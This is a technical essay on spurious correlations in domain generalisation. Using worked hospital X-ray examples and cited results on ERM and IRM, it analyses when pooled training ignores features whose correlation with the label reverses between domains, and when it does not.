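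The row for 5/7 shows the opposite case, in which X2 is uncorrelated with the label in the pooled data but still gets a weight of −0.12. X2 is negatively correlated with ε and positively correlated with X1, and these correlations offset each other in its covariance with Y. The regression separates them by raising the weight on X1 to 1.05 and giving X2 a negative weight. Screening features by their pooled correlation with the label would therefore drop X2 here, even though the regression uses it, and flag X2 in the earlier case, where its weight is zero.

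The *average spurious correlation*, which is the mean correlation between X2 and Y across domains, weighted by each domain's share of the data, can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a quarter of the data comes from a domain with a coefficient of 3 and the rest from a domain with a coefficient of −1, with all other parameters equal to 1. Then c = 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0, and X2 gets no weight. But the correlations in the two domains are 0.97 and −0.82, which gives a weighted average of −0.37. The two measures differ because correlations cannot exceed 1, while least squares depends on covariances, which grow with the scale of the feature. If a hospital recorded X2 in units a third of the size, its contribution to c would triple.

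A sound test would fit Y on the invariant features alone, then check whether the errors correlate with X2 over the pooled data. This requires knowing which features are invariant, which is usually what one is trying to find out.

### Features that arrive mixed together

Nothing above requires X1 and X2 to be separate columns in the data. A camera records pixels, and each pixel may depend on both the shadow and the mark. Suppose the instrument records

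U = X1 + X2 and V = X1 − X2

in both hospitals. Any linear predictor in U and V is also a linear predictor in X1 and X2, and the reverse holds too, because one can recover X1 and X2 from U and V. The two regressions therefore choose from the same set of predictors and find the same best one. The same argument works for any invertible linear mixing, provided it does not change between domains.

The individual weights do change. A's optimum was 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, which is 0.5·U, and B's is 0.5·V. With equal shares, the pooled optimum is X1, or 0.5·U + 0.5·V. A regression on either domain alone uses one column, while the pooled regression uses both, even though it is the only one of the three that ignores the spurious feature.

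In these coordinates, no weight is zero, but the prediction still doesn't depend on X2. Raising X2 by 1 with X1 fixed raises U by 1 and lowers V by 1, and the two changes cancel in the prediction. Finding this from the weights requires knowing which direction in the data corresponds to the spurious feature, because inspecting each weight separately can't reveal it.

### Theorems that say pooling is biased

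*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the best-known comparison of pooled training with a method built for invariance, seems to contradict all of this. It makes a two-part comparison of ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, which looks for a representation of the data on which the same predictor is best in every domain.

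The first part covers *covariate shift*, where the distribution of the inputs differs between domains but the expected label given all the inputs is the same. ERM and IRM then converge to the same predictor, because the function that predicts best in every domain also predicts best on any mixture of them. They also need similar amounts of data. In terms of the cancellation condition, the covariance between features and noise is zero in each domain, so no cancellation between domains is needed.

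The second part covers two kinds of spurious feature. One is *anti-causal*, meaning that the label causes it, as Y causes X2 here. The other comes from a *confounder*, a hidden variable that influences both the feature and the noise in the label. Ahuja and colleagues state in their introduction that ERM uses both kinds even with infinite data.

The cancellation condition also applies to confounders, because it depends only on the covariance of X2 with ε, whatever its source. If a hidden variable H is part of ε and X2 contains s_e·H, then c is the sum over domains of π_e·s_e times the variance of H in that domain. This sum is zero for mirror-image domains, as before.

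None of the assumptions of the theorem, Proposition 17 in the supplement, excludes the cancellation. The theorem assumes a linear model with a fixed mixing of the features, the same noise variance in every domain, a positive share for each domain and an invertible covariance matrix in each. The mirror-image model satisfies all of these. The theorem also requires bounded variables, which Gaussian ones are not, but we can replace X1, ε and η with coin flips with values +1 and −1. This model satisfies every assumption, and its weight on X2 is still exactly zero.

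Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM is biased "except over a set of measure zero" of possible domain shares. Exact cancellation between domains is excluded by this exception, not by any of their assumptions. In the proof, they compute the slope of the pooled error at the invariant predictor. This slope is proportional to the average of the domains' covariances between features and noise, weighted by the domains' shares, so ERM is unbiased exactly when the average is zero. They then suppose the shares are drawn uniformly at random from all possible ones. With two mirror-image domains, only an exact 50-50 split makes the average zero, and the probability of drawing that split is zero.

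That is mathematically correct but has little bearing on practice, for two reasons. First, people don't choose shares at random. When they assemble a dataset from two sources, they often take the same number of examples from each, and for mirror-image domains equal shares are the one case where the weight is exactly zero. Second, a weight doesn't have to be exactly zero to be harmless. With the formula m/(3 − m²), the weight on X2 is below 0.1 in absolute value whenever A's share is between about 35% and 65%. A share drawn uniformly at random falls in that range 29% of the time.

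A fair objection to the first point is that equal shares only help if the coefficients and noise variances also match, and there is no reason to expect them to match in natural data. I trust the second point more, because it doesn't depend on anything being exact.

Ahuja and colleagues' experiments on coloured digits show how much label noise matters. In the covariate-shift version, the team left the labels clean and created the colour correlation by choosing which images to keep. Shape then determines the label completely, so there is no ε for colour to predict. ERM's test error fell from 47% with 1,000 training images to 8% with 60,000. In the anti-causal version, which has noisy labels, it fell only from 78% to 72%. These experiments do not test a reversal between training domains, because the correlation with colour reverses only in the test domain, as it does in the original coloured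 digits.

In one of Ahuja and colleagues' regression experiments, with ten features and a confounder, ERM's squared distance from the invariant weights was 0.07 after 2,000 samples, the same as IRM's. They explain that ERM is still biased in this setup, but only very slightly.

Two papers treat the exception differently. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) analyses a pooled regression in which each weight is either exactly zero or drawn from a bell curve. It proves that the regression comes to favour sets of features that include spurious ones, under a condition "preventing cross-environment cancellation of spurious effects". *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (2026) instead says that spurious effects in different environments generally do not cancel, and offers the intuition that a feature is spurious in the pool if it correlates with the noise in at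 least one environment. This intuition can fail completely for a feature whose correlation reverses sign between environments.

How often the effects nearly cancel depends on the number of domains. Suppose there are K domains of equal size, all parameters have size 1, and the sign of the coefficient in each domain is an independent coin flip. The average sign m then has a standard deviation of 1/√K. With two domains, the signs agree half the time, and pooling then offers no protection. With 100 domains, m is typically about 0.1 in size and the weight on X2 about 0.03, even without deliberate balancing. But if 70 of the 100 domains share a sign, m is 0.4 and the weight is 0.14, and adding more domains in the same proportion will not reduce the weight.

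## Classification: the average correlation and the point where the classifier switches

The regressions so far predicted a number, so any weight on the spurious feature changed the prediction. A classifier chooses between two diagnoses, so it can give the scanner mark a nonzero weight without the mark ever changing the diagnosis.

### The model and its weights

Let Y be +1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one, with both equally common in every hospital. Given the label, the two features are independent and follow bell curves:

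X1 has mean k·Y and variance v

X2 has mean s_e·Y and variance τ²

k is the same in every domain, while s_e varies between domains and can change sign. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses this model with several features of each kind.

A linear classifier computes a score g = a·X1 + b·X2 and uses its sign to make the diagnosis. Logistic regression chooses the weights that minimise the average *logistic loss*, log(1 + e^(−Y·g)), which is small when g is large in magnitude and has the same sign as Y. In a single domain, the best weights are 2k/v on X1 and 2s_e/τ² on X2. If k, v and τ² are all 1, and s_e is +1 in A and −1 in B, the best weights are (2, 2) in A and (2, −2) in B.

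Their plain average is (2, 0), which is the invariant predictor. Plain averaging works here, unlike in the regression example, because X2 does not depend on X1 within each class, so the weight on X1 does not have to compensate for any such dependence.

### The slope at zero weight

To see what pooled training does, start from the invariant predictor and ask whether a small weight on X2 would lower the loss. Write q for the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, which is 1/(1 + e^(Y·g)). The slope of the average loss with respect to b is then

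−mean(q·Y·X2).

At b = 0, q depends only on X1 and Y. The product Y·X2 equals s_e plus noise that is independent of both. The slope is therefore

−Σ_e π_e s_e q_e,

where q_e is the mean of q in domain e. If X1 has the same distribution given the label in every domain, all the q_e equal one positive number, and the slope is zero exactly when

Σ_e π_e s_e = 0.

The logistic loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so a point where the slopes in both weights are zero is the minimum. Pooled logistic regression therefore ignores X2 if and only if the weighted mean of the s_e is zero. The noise variance τ² does not affect this condition, even if it differs between hospitals.

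This is the cancellation condition again. If we code sick as 1 and healthy as 0, q·Y is the label minus the predicted probability, so the condition still requires X2 to be uncorrelated with the invariant predictor's error. Checking the pooled correlation between X2 and the label was unreliable for regression but is sound here, because their pooled covariance is exactly Σ_e π_e s_e.

A zero average correlation no longer guarantees that the classifier ignores the mark if the distribution of X1 differs between hospitals. Suppose a clear lung image indicates the right diagnosis nine times in ten at either hospital, and an ambiguous image gives no information about it. In Hospital A, 20% of images are ambiguous, and in Hospital B, 60% are. The invariant predictor puts an average probability of 0.244 on the wrong label in A and 0.372 in B. With equal shares of the data and coefficients of +1 in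 A and −1 in B, the terms no longer cancel, and the mark gets a small negative weight. Each patient in B has more influence than each patient in A, as with the hospital with noisier labels in the regression, so the terms would cancel only if about 60% of the data came from A.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) define tasks that should be easy for ERM. They impose both of the conditions used here, an identical distribution of the invariant features and independence given the label. They note that it is easier to make ERM fail without the first condition.

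Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove a theorem about their model in which a reversed test domain causes almost total failure. The theorem assumes that the pooled weights on the spurious features work reasonably well in every training domain. A single feature that reverses between training domains violates this assumption, because any positive weight is wrong in B and any negative weight is wrong in A. They note that ERM might ignore features that are not at least moderately predictive across all domains.

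### Two binary features

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) replaces the bell curves with two features that are each +1 or −1, like the shadow and the mark in the hospital table. The reliability γ is the mean of Y·X1, so the invariant feature X1 agrees with the label Y with probability (1 + γ)/2 in every domain. The correlation ρ_e is the mean of Y·X2 in domain e, so the spurious feature X2 agrees with the label with probability (1 + ρ_e)/2 in that domain. The shadow is right in 75% of cases, so γ = 0.5, and the mark has correlations of +0.6 and −0.6 in the two hospitals. Whether one feature is right is independent of whether the other is.

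In this model, what pooled training can learn about the mark depends only on the average spurious correlation, ρ̄ = Σ_e π_e ρ_e. Li adds a *ridge penalty* to the logistic loss. This penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, and it discourages large weights.

Li's first theorem covers a perfect invariant feature, with γ = 1. If ρ̄ is between 0 and 1 and λ is positive, then

0 < weight on X2 < weight on X1.

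The classifier uses the spurious feature but makes no mistakes in any domain, even one where that feature always indicates the wrong class.

The proof replaces the two weights by their sum and their difference. The sum is the size of the score when the features agree, and the difference is the size when they conflict. The objective splits into one problem for each:

(1 + ρ̄)/2 · log(1 + e^(−sum)) + λ/4 · sum²

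(1 − ρ̄)/2 · log(1 + e^(−difference)) + λ/4 · difference²

The penalized loss is lowest when the sum and the difference of the weights are both positive, because X1 is always right and a larger score in its direction lowers the loss until the penalty outweighs the gain. The best sum is larger than the best difference because X1 and X2 agree more often than they disagree. The weight on X2 is therefore positive, but since the difference is also positive, the classifier follows X1 whenever the two disagree.

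The penalty is needed because, with a perfect feature, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimise it. The penalty also affects how much weight the mark gets relative to the shadow. With ρ̄ = 0.8 and λ = 1, the weights are about 0.36 on the shadow and 0.27 on the mark. With λ = 0.001, they are about 4.8 and 0.9, so the mark matters much less relative to the shadow. This fits a result of Nagarajan and colleagues that, for the same two features, the classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin gives the spurious feature no weight. Ridge-penalised logistic regression approaches that classifier as the penalty vanishes.

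### The switch

Li's second theorem drops the generous assumption that the invariant feature is perfect and allows it to be noisy. If ρ̄ > γ, the ridge-penalised classifier always predicts the value of X2. If 0 < ρ̄ < γ, it always predicts the value of X1. This threshold is exact and does not depend on λ.

A short argument shows why. Write L(a, b) for the pooled loss with weight a on X1 and b on X2. Swapping the two weights changes the loss by

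L(a, b) − L(b, a) = (ρ̄ − γ)/2 · (a − b),

and leaves the ridge penalty unchanged. If ρ̄ is larger than γ, any classifier with more weight on X1 than on X2 can therefore lower its loss by swapping them, so it cannot be the optimum.

Without the penalty we can write the weights down. Because the errors of the two features are independent, even after pooling, the optimal weights are

weight on X1: log((1 + γ)/(1 − γ))

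weight on X2: log((1 + ρ̄)/(1 − ρ̄))

These are the true log-odds given the two features, so a nonlinear classifier with the same two inputs could not do better on the pooled data. When ρ̄ is negative, so is the weight on X2, and the classifier switches to predicting the opposite of X2 once ρ̄ falls below −γ.

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) had already worked out cases on both sides of the threshold, using squared loss. They used the model as a simplified version of the coloured digits, with shape as X1 and colour as X2. For γ = 0.5 and training correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, the pooled predictor returns 0.89 when shape and colour both indicate +1, and −0.31 when shape indicates +1 and colour −1, so it follows the colour. For γ = 0.8 and training correlations of 0.6 and 0.5, the two values are 0.94 and 0.45, so the predictor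 follows the shape and a conflicting colour only lowers its confidence.

That lower confidence still raises the loss. In a test domain where the colour correlation is −0.8, the second predictor has a loss of 0.28, compared with 0.18 for the invariant predictor, even though both classify every example the same way.

### Weight, decision and failure

Li's model has separate conditions for a spurious correlation in the training data, a classifier that uses it and a failure at test time, which researchers often treat as one event. The conditions below assume that ρ̄ is positive and that the invariant feature is sometimes wrong.

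| What happens | When |
|---|---|
| X2 gets some weight | ρ̄ > 0 |
| X2 decides every prediction | ρ̄ > γ |
| The classifier does worse than the invariant rule in a test domain | ρ̄ > γ and test correlation below γ |
| The classifier does worse than chance there | ρ̄ > γ and test correlation below 0 |

Once the classifier has switched to relying entirely on the mark, its error in a test domain is (1 − ρ_test)/2, compared with (1 − γ)/2 for the invariant rule. It will therefore do better than the invariant rule at a new hospital where the mark is still more reliable than the shadow (ρ_test > γ). Someone who measured only its accuracy there would not notice the problem.

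Li illustrates this with a simulation in which γ = 0.55 and ρ̄ = 0.80. Only the test domain changes; the training distribution stays the same. Li fits the classifier 1,400 times at each of 15 sample sizes between 20 and 600. When the test domain's correlation is −0.30, the error approaches the 65% that the formula gives for the spurious rule, which is worse than guessing. When the correlation is 0.70, the formula gives 15%, and the fitted classifiers do better than the invariant rule's 22.5%.

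With few examples, a classifier may not switch to the spurious rule even when ρ̄ exceeds γ. Li proves that a learner that picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer errors on n training examples will pick the spurious one with probability at least 1 − exp(−n(ρ̄ − γ)²/8). With the simulation's numbers, this lower bound is about 79% for 200 examples and 99% for 600.

### What a partial reversal does

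A reversal between training domains affects this classifier only by lowering ρ̄. The pooled optimum is the same whether an average of 0.2 comes from two hospitals with correlations of 0.2 each or from two with correlations of 0.8 and −0.4.

Mixing the second pair of hospitals in equal parts gives ρ̄ = 0.2. With the lung shadow at γ = 0.5, the shadow gets a weight of log 3, or 1.10, and the mark gets log 1.5, or 0.41. The mark still has some weight, but the classifier always follows the shadow when the two disagree. The table varies the share of hospital A, the one with the correlation of 0.8.

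| Share of A | ρ̄ | Weight on mark | Diagnosis follows | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | −0.85 | shadow | 75% | 75% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 | shadow | 75% | 75% |
| 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.41 | shadow | 75% | 75% |
| 2/3 | 0.4 | 0.85 | shadow | 75% | 75% |
| 5/6 | 0.6 | 1.39 | mark | 90% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.20 | mark | 90% | 30% |

As A's share of the data grows, the weight on the mark rises smoothly, but accuracy in B stays at 75% until that share reaches three quarters, then drops to 30%. Exact balance is unnecessary in this example, but accuracy is the same just below the threshold as at exact balance, so it doesn't show how close a dataset is to the drop.

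The leftover weight on the mark distorts the classifier's probabilities even when it changes no diagnosis. With equal shares of A and B, the classifier gives a patient with both a shadow and a mark an 82% chance of being sick. The true figure is 96% in A and 56% in B. In a new hospital where the mark's correlation is −0.9, the classifier is still right 75% of the time, but its average logistic loss is 0.715. That is worse than the 0.693 from answering "50%" for every patient, and worse than the invariant predictor's 0.562. The distortion does harm if doctors use the probabilities to decide whom to treat first.

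Researchers sometimes design data so that the opposite correlations cancel exactly. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) trains a model to find logical rules in tables of binary features, and adds three spurious features to each table whose correlations with the label are opposite in different environments. It shuffles the rows to hide the environments, and over the whole table each spurious feature is independent of the label. The paper presents this as a difficulty, because simple correlation cannot separate spurious features from causal ones. For a pooled linear classifier it is more of a help, because a feature with no average correlation is not useful for prediction on its own. The case of several such features together needs separate analysis.

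### Where the threshold stops applying

Li describes the model as minimal and the simulations as checks on the theorems, not as evidence about real datasets. Some of the model's conclusions are more robust to changes in its assumptions than others.

The safe zone below γ exists because the features are binary. If they are normally distributed instead, some patients have X1 close to zero, and even a small weight on X2 can change their diagnosis. If k and the variances are 1, and domains with s_e = 0.8 and s_e = −0.4 are pooled in equal parts, X2 gets roughly 0.15 times the weight of X1. This weight lowers accuracy from 84% to 80% in a new domain with s_e = −1, and to about 60% in one with s_e = −5. Partial cancellation still helps, but there is no threshold below which X2 stops affecting the diagnoses.

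Even when the correlations cancel exactly, the pooled classifier can still use the spurious feature if the two features' errors are not independent. In the hospital table, this happens if the mark in B agrees with the diagnosis in only 10% of the cases where the shadow is right and in 50% of the cases where the shadow is wrong. The mark still agrees in 20% of B's cases overall, so ρ̄ is still zero, but the pooled classifier gives the mark a weight of 0.21, against 1.14 for the shadow. Cases where the shadow is wrong count for more in the slope, and in those cases the mark is reliable in A but useless in B.

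Li's theorems also require both features to have the same scale, because a ridge penalty acts on the weights, and a feature recorded in large units needs only a small weight. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the penalty therefore favours directions in which the data vary a lot. In the example with a perfect shadow, ρ̄ = 0.8 and λ = 1, recording the mark as ±10 instead of ±1 raises its contribution to the score from 0.27 to 1.86, while the shadow's falls from 0.36 to 0.19. The classifier then follows the mark when the two disagree, and misdiagnoses one training patient in ten. The paper's remedy is to rescale the data first so that every direction has equal variance. If ρ̄ is exactly zero, the units make no difference, because the slope at zero weight is zero on any scale.

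Extra features can cause the same failure without a penalty. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with a perfect stable feature, a spurious feature scaled up by 10, and 298 features of pure noise. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. The classifier's accuracy was 100% on the training examples and less than 40% on the test examples. It had used the spurious feature to classify the majority of the training examples and the noise features to memorise the exceptions.

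In Li's model, both features are equally easy to use, and a perfect invariant feature would prevent all errors on examples where the spurious feature contradicts the label. This need not hold for a neural network. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a two-layer network trained on data whose label is determined by whether two inputs differ, a rule that no linear function of those inputs can express. A third input is only correlated with the label, but the network learns it first, and exponentially fast. If the share of examples where the third input contradicts the label shrinks quickly enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy on those examples tends to zero, even when there is enough data to learn the true rule if the third input were absent.

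## Several spurious features: why reversing each one may not be enough

Many features of a real X-ray change between hospitals. Besides the scanner mark, these might include image contrast and the patient's position. Even if each one reverses between the training hospitals, pooled training may still use them, because a linear model can combine them into a new feature that doesn't reverse.

### Two features that reverse and a sum that does not

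This example uses the bell-curve classification model again, in which each feature's mean is the label times a coefficient, but with two spurious features. X2 is the size of the mark and X3 is the contrast. They are independent given the label. X1 has a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1 in both hospitals, while X2 and X3 each have a variance of 0.1. The last two columns give the accuracy of the rule "a high value means sick".

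| Feature | Coefficient in A | Coefficient in B | Average | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 84% | 84% |
| X2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 99.9% | 6% |
| X3 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 6% | 99.9% |
| X2 + X3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 87% | 87% |

On the pooled data, X2 and X3 alone each predict correctly 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Their sum predicts correctly 87% of the time in both hospitals, more often than the invariant feature does.

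Pooled logistic regression will use the sum of X2 and X3. If we swap the two hospitals and swap X2 with X3, the pooled data stay the same, so the two features must get equal weights. The optimal weights are 2 on X1 and 5 on each of X2 and X3, and the classifier is right 93% of the time in both training hospitals. In a new hospital where both spurious coefficients have the opposite sign from hospital A's, it is right 43% of the time.

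The average coefficient of X2 is 0.25, so its reversal is incomplete, and a regression without X3 would still give X2 a small weight. With squared loss, that weight is 0.38 times the weight of X1, but it rises to 2.5 times when X3 is included. This is because the change in X2's coefficient between hospitals acts as noise in the pooled data. The coefficient is 0.75 above its average in A and 0.75 below it in B, and X3's coefficient shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction. Adding the two features therefore cancels this noise and keeps the signal.

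Zhou and colleagues warn that every feature's coefficient can vary a lot between domains while the coefficients hardly vary along some direction. They measure this with a matrix built from the differences between the domains' coefficient vectors. In the example, the difference between A and B is (1.5, −1.5), so each coefficient changes by 1.5 in size, but the matrix has an eigenvalue of zero in the direction of the two features' sum. Checking each feature separately would show two strongly unstable features and miss the stable combination.

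### When the whole set cancels

With d spurious features, the coefficient s_e becomes a vector of d numbers. The condition for one feature carries over to each of them. If X1 has the same distribution given the label everywhere, pooled logistic regression ignores all the spurious features if and only if

Σ_e π_e s_e = 0,

where the zero is now a vector. Each feature must average to exactly zero, and changing sign somewhere is not enough.

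A combination of the features with weights p has a coefficient of p·s_e in domain e. If the weighted average of the vectors s_e is zero, the same weighted average of p·s_e is zero for every p, so no combination can have a positive coefficient in every domain.

Suppose that the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. Then the equations p·s_e = 1, one for each domain, have a solution, so some combination of the spurious features predicts the label equally well in all the training domains, however often the individual features change sign. Independence requires at least as many spurious features as domains, but with few domains and many features, the vectors are almost always independent.

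Two domains are enough to cancel any number of spurious features if B's vector is exactly −1 times A's and the domains are pooled in equal shares. The problem arises when features reverse by different amounts or in different domains.

Adding a third hospital can make pooled training ignore both features, but only if the sum reverses there. If Hospital C has coefficients (−0.5, −0.5), the three coefficient vectors average to zero when the hospitals are pooled equally, and pooled training ignores both. If C has coefficients (1, 1) instead, the sum has a positive coefficient in all three hospitals, and pooled training uses it.

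Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that ERM might ignore features that don't predict well in every domain if the domains' vectors are close enough to perpendicular. I doubt this, because perpendicular vectors don't cancel. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but the sum of the two features has a coefficient of 1 in both domains. More generally, the average of E perpendicular vectors of the same length points partly along each of them, so it is a usable predictor in every training domain.

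A small example in Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, shows this happening. Each input consists of four bits, and every domain contains three kinds of input:

- Half of the inputs are all zeros and have the label 0.
- Another 40% have the label 1. Their first bit is on in every domain, together with one other bit that depends on the domain: the second bit in the first training domain, the third in the second and the fourth in the test domain.
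- The remaining 10% have only the first bit on, and 70% of these have the label 0.

The first bit is the invariant feature, which predicts the label with 93% accuracy in every domain. The second bit is 97% accurate in the first training domain and 57% accurate in the second, for an average of 77%. The third bit has the same accuracies with the domains swapped. Each of these two bits is less accurate on average than the invariant bit, but a rule that predicts 1 when either of them is on is 97% accurate in both training domains.

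Pooled ERM learned that rule. Its weights on the four bits were 2.8, 3.3, 3.3 and 0.0, and it was 97% accurate in training but 57% accurate in the test domain, where neither of the two bits is ever on. Shi and colleagues' method, which rewards agreement between the domains' gradients, reached 93% in both. Its weights were 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.0, so the spurious bits still had some weight, but not enough to decide the prediction.

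Each of these bits is useful in one training domain and always off in the other, so their average correlation with the label is positive. The example shows how features that look weak separately can add up, but the bits don't reverse between domains, so it doesn't show opposite correlations failing to cancel.

### How slowly random reversals cancel

Suppose nobody balances the domains, and every coefficient in every domain is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Each component of the average vector over E equal domains then has variance 1/E. There are d components, so the expected squared length of the average is

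d/E.

With 100 domains and one spurious feature, the average again has a length of about 0.1. With 100 spurious features, its length is about 1, as large as the coefficient of a single feature that never reverses. Averaging shrinks the vector about tenfold in both cases, from about 1 to 0.1 and from about 10 to 1. But the length that remains grows relative to the invariant feature's coefficient as the number of spurious features increases.

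With many more features than domains, the average vector even predicts well in each training domain. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of the average with any one domain's vector is about d/E, for d features and E domains. With 100 features and 10 domains, that is about 10, give or take 3, so it is almost always positive.

The d/E formula is also too optimistic when E is only a little larger than d. A regression can use a combination of features that varies little between domains, as it did with X2 + X3, instead of using the features in proportion to their averages. To measure the gain, define the *signal* of a combination as its squared average coefficient divided by its variance given the label, where the variance includes changes between domains. If the coefficients are normally distributed and there is little other noise, the best combination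 has an expected signal of d/(E − d − 2) when E exceeds d + 2.

For random vectors whose distribution is symmetric about zero, the probability that some combination has a positive coefficient in every domain equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in E − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The table gives all three quantities for five spurious features. For comparison, X1 in the first example has a signal of 1.

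| Domains | d/E | Expected signal of the best combination | Chance that some combination works in every domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | very large, limited only by other noise | 100% |
| 8 | 0.63 | 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.054 | almost 0 |

With ten domains, twice the number of spurious features, there is still an even chance that some rule using only spurious features points the right way in every domain. With 100 domains, the simple formula is close to the exact one.

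### A test with five spurious features

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) proposed six small problems for methods that are supposed to find invariant features. Example 3 has random reversals of the kind just described. It has five invariant features, whose means are +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other in every domain. It also has five spurious features, whose means are drawn from a standard normal distribution separately for each domain, with opposite signs for the two classes. The spurious means are therefore typically about ten times as large as the invariant ones, and each spurious feature has a 75% chance of changing sign across three domains.

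The team trained on three domains with 10,000 examples each and repeated the procedure 50 times. In the test data, they shuffled the spurious features among the examples, which keeps the features' size but removes their connection with the label. They also trained an "oracle" by applying ERM to training data with shuffled spurious features.

Pooled ERM had test errors of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.47 in the three domains, and the oracle had 0.00 in each. Three random vectors in five dimensions are linearly independent, so some combination of the spurious features separates the classes almost perfectly in all three training domains. After the shuffling, that combination is still large but no longer related to the class, and the classifier does little better than guessing. If Aubin and colleagues had reversed the spurious features instead of shuffling them, a classifier that relied on them would have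 been wrong nearly every time.

Methods that use the domain labels did little better with three domains. IRM's errors were 0.48 to 0.49. ANDMask, which updates the model only in directions where the gradients of most domains have the same sign, had the lowest errors, 0.32 to 0.36.

It is unclear how noisy the features are. Aubin and colleagues' notation gives them a variance of 0.1, but the best classifier on the invariant features would then be wrong 24% of the time, which doesn't fit the oracle's reported error of 0.00. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) reran the test in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* and give 0.1 as the standard deviation. The lowest possible error is then about 1.3%, which is much closer to the oracle's result.

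Aubin and colleagues then varied the number of domains from two to ten. IRM and ANDMask came close to the oracle at about six domains, one more than the number of spurious features. A third method, IGA, which penalises differences between the domains' gradients, did no better than ERM. When they rotated the data so that each column mixed invariant and spurious features, IRM's results got no worse, but ANDMask's collapsed. When Wang and colleagues reran the experiment, their own method matched the oracle with more than five domains, while IRM and the other methods needed more domains than that.

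Six domains can be enough for a method that compares them, such as IRM, but too few for pooled ERM. IRM accepts a spurious combination of features only if it works equally well in every domain, and six domains are enough to rule that out. Pooled ERM benefits from any combination that helps on average, and with six random domains and five spurious features, there is a 97% chance that some combination has the right sign in every domain.

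Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, classify Example 3 as a problem where the invariant features carry only part of the available information about the label. They summarise the results on such problems as "ERM fails, IRM succeeds sometimes".

### How many domains are enough

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, in the bell-curve model, the invariant predictor is the best solution of the IRM objective if and only if there are more domains than spurious dimensions, apart from degenerate cases. The result assumes unlimited data from each domain and the same variance for all the spurious features within a domain.

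Their proof for too few domains uses a combination like X2 + X3. If the domains' vectors are linearly independent, one can choose p so that the combination's coefficient in each domain is a fixed number c times the noise variance there. The best weight for such a feature is twice its coefficient divided by its variance, which is 2c in every domain, so IRM accepts it. The resulting classifier has a lower loss than the invariant predictor because it adds an informative feature to the same invariant features. If c is large enough, even a classifier that uses only spurious features beats the invariant predictor, as the sum did with 87%.

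Each further domain adds an equation that the combination must satisfy. Once the equations outnumber the spurious dimensions, only the invariant features satisfy them all. In the example with two spurious features, IRM would therefore accept the sum with Hospitals A and B alone, but reject it once Hospital C was added with coefficients (1, 1). Pooled ERM would rely on the sum even more after C was added, because the sum's average coefficient would rise from 0.5 to 1.

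Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the spurious ones 99.8%. With up to six training domains, IRM mostly behaved like ERM and failed badly when the team reversed the spurious correlations. With more than six, it came close to the invariant predictor, although the team had to tune the training carefully to stop it from collapsing into the ERM solution. The spurious correlations carried over to new, unreversed domains from the same source, so they must have largely agreed across domains. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the number of domains, but not of reversal during training.

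The number of domains needed depends on what a method compares. Wang and colleagues show that two domains can be enough, whatever the number of spurious features, if the spurious features are noisier in one domain than in the other. The invariant features have the same covariance in both domains, so subtracting one domain's covariance matrix from the other's removes them and reveals the spurious directions. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) allows more complicated noise and proves that a number of domains proportional to the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions is enough for its method. In each round, the method uses a new group of domains to discard directions whose covariances do not match.

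Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume nothing about how the domains are related except that a single classifier has a reasonably low error in every one. They ask how many randomly drawn domains a learner needs to do nearly as well in almost all new ones. In the worst case, that number grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, a standard measure of a model class's flexibility. For linear classifiers, the VC dimension is about the number of features. The learner that achieves this minimises the error in the worst training domain, whereas pooled ERM minimises the average. Dwork and colleagues point out that an average error of 25% could mean 0% error in three quarters of the domains and 100% in the rest.

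Minimising the worst error wouldn't help with Hospitals A and B, though. The pooled classifier is already equally accurate in each, and no linear classifier is more accurate than it in both hospitals.

### When high training accuracy is a warning

Chen and colleagues also prove a result about accurate classifiers. Let k be the length of the invariant features' mean vector, and r the smallest standard deviation of the noise in any direction. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Their Theorem 4.2 says that if a linear classifier has an accuracy of at least

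Φ(2k/r)

in every training domain, then it is wrong at least half the time in every test domain that reverses all the spurious means of a training domain.

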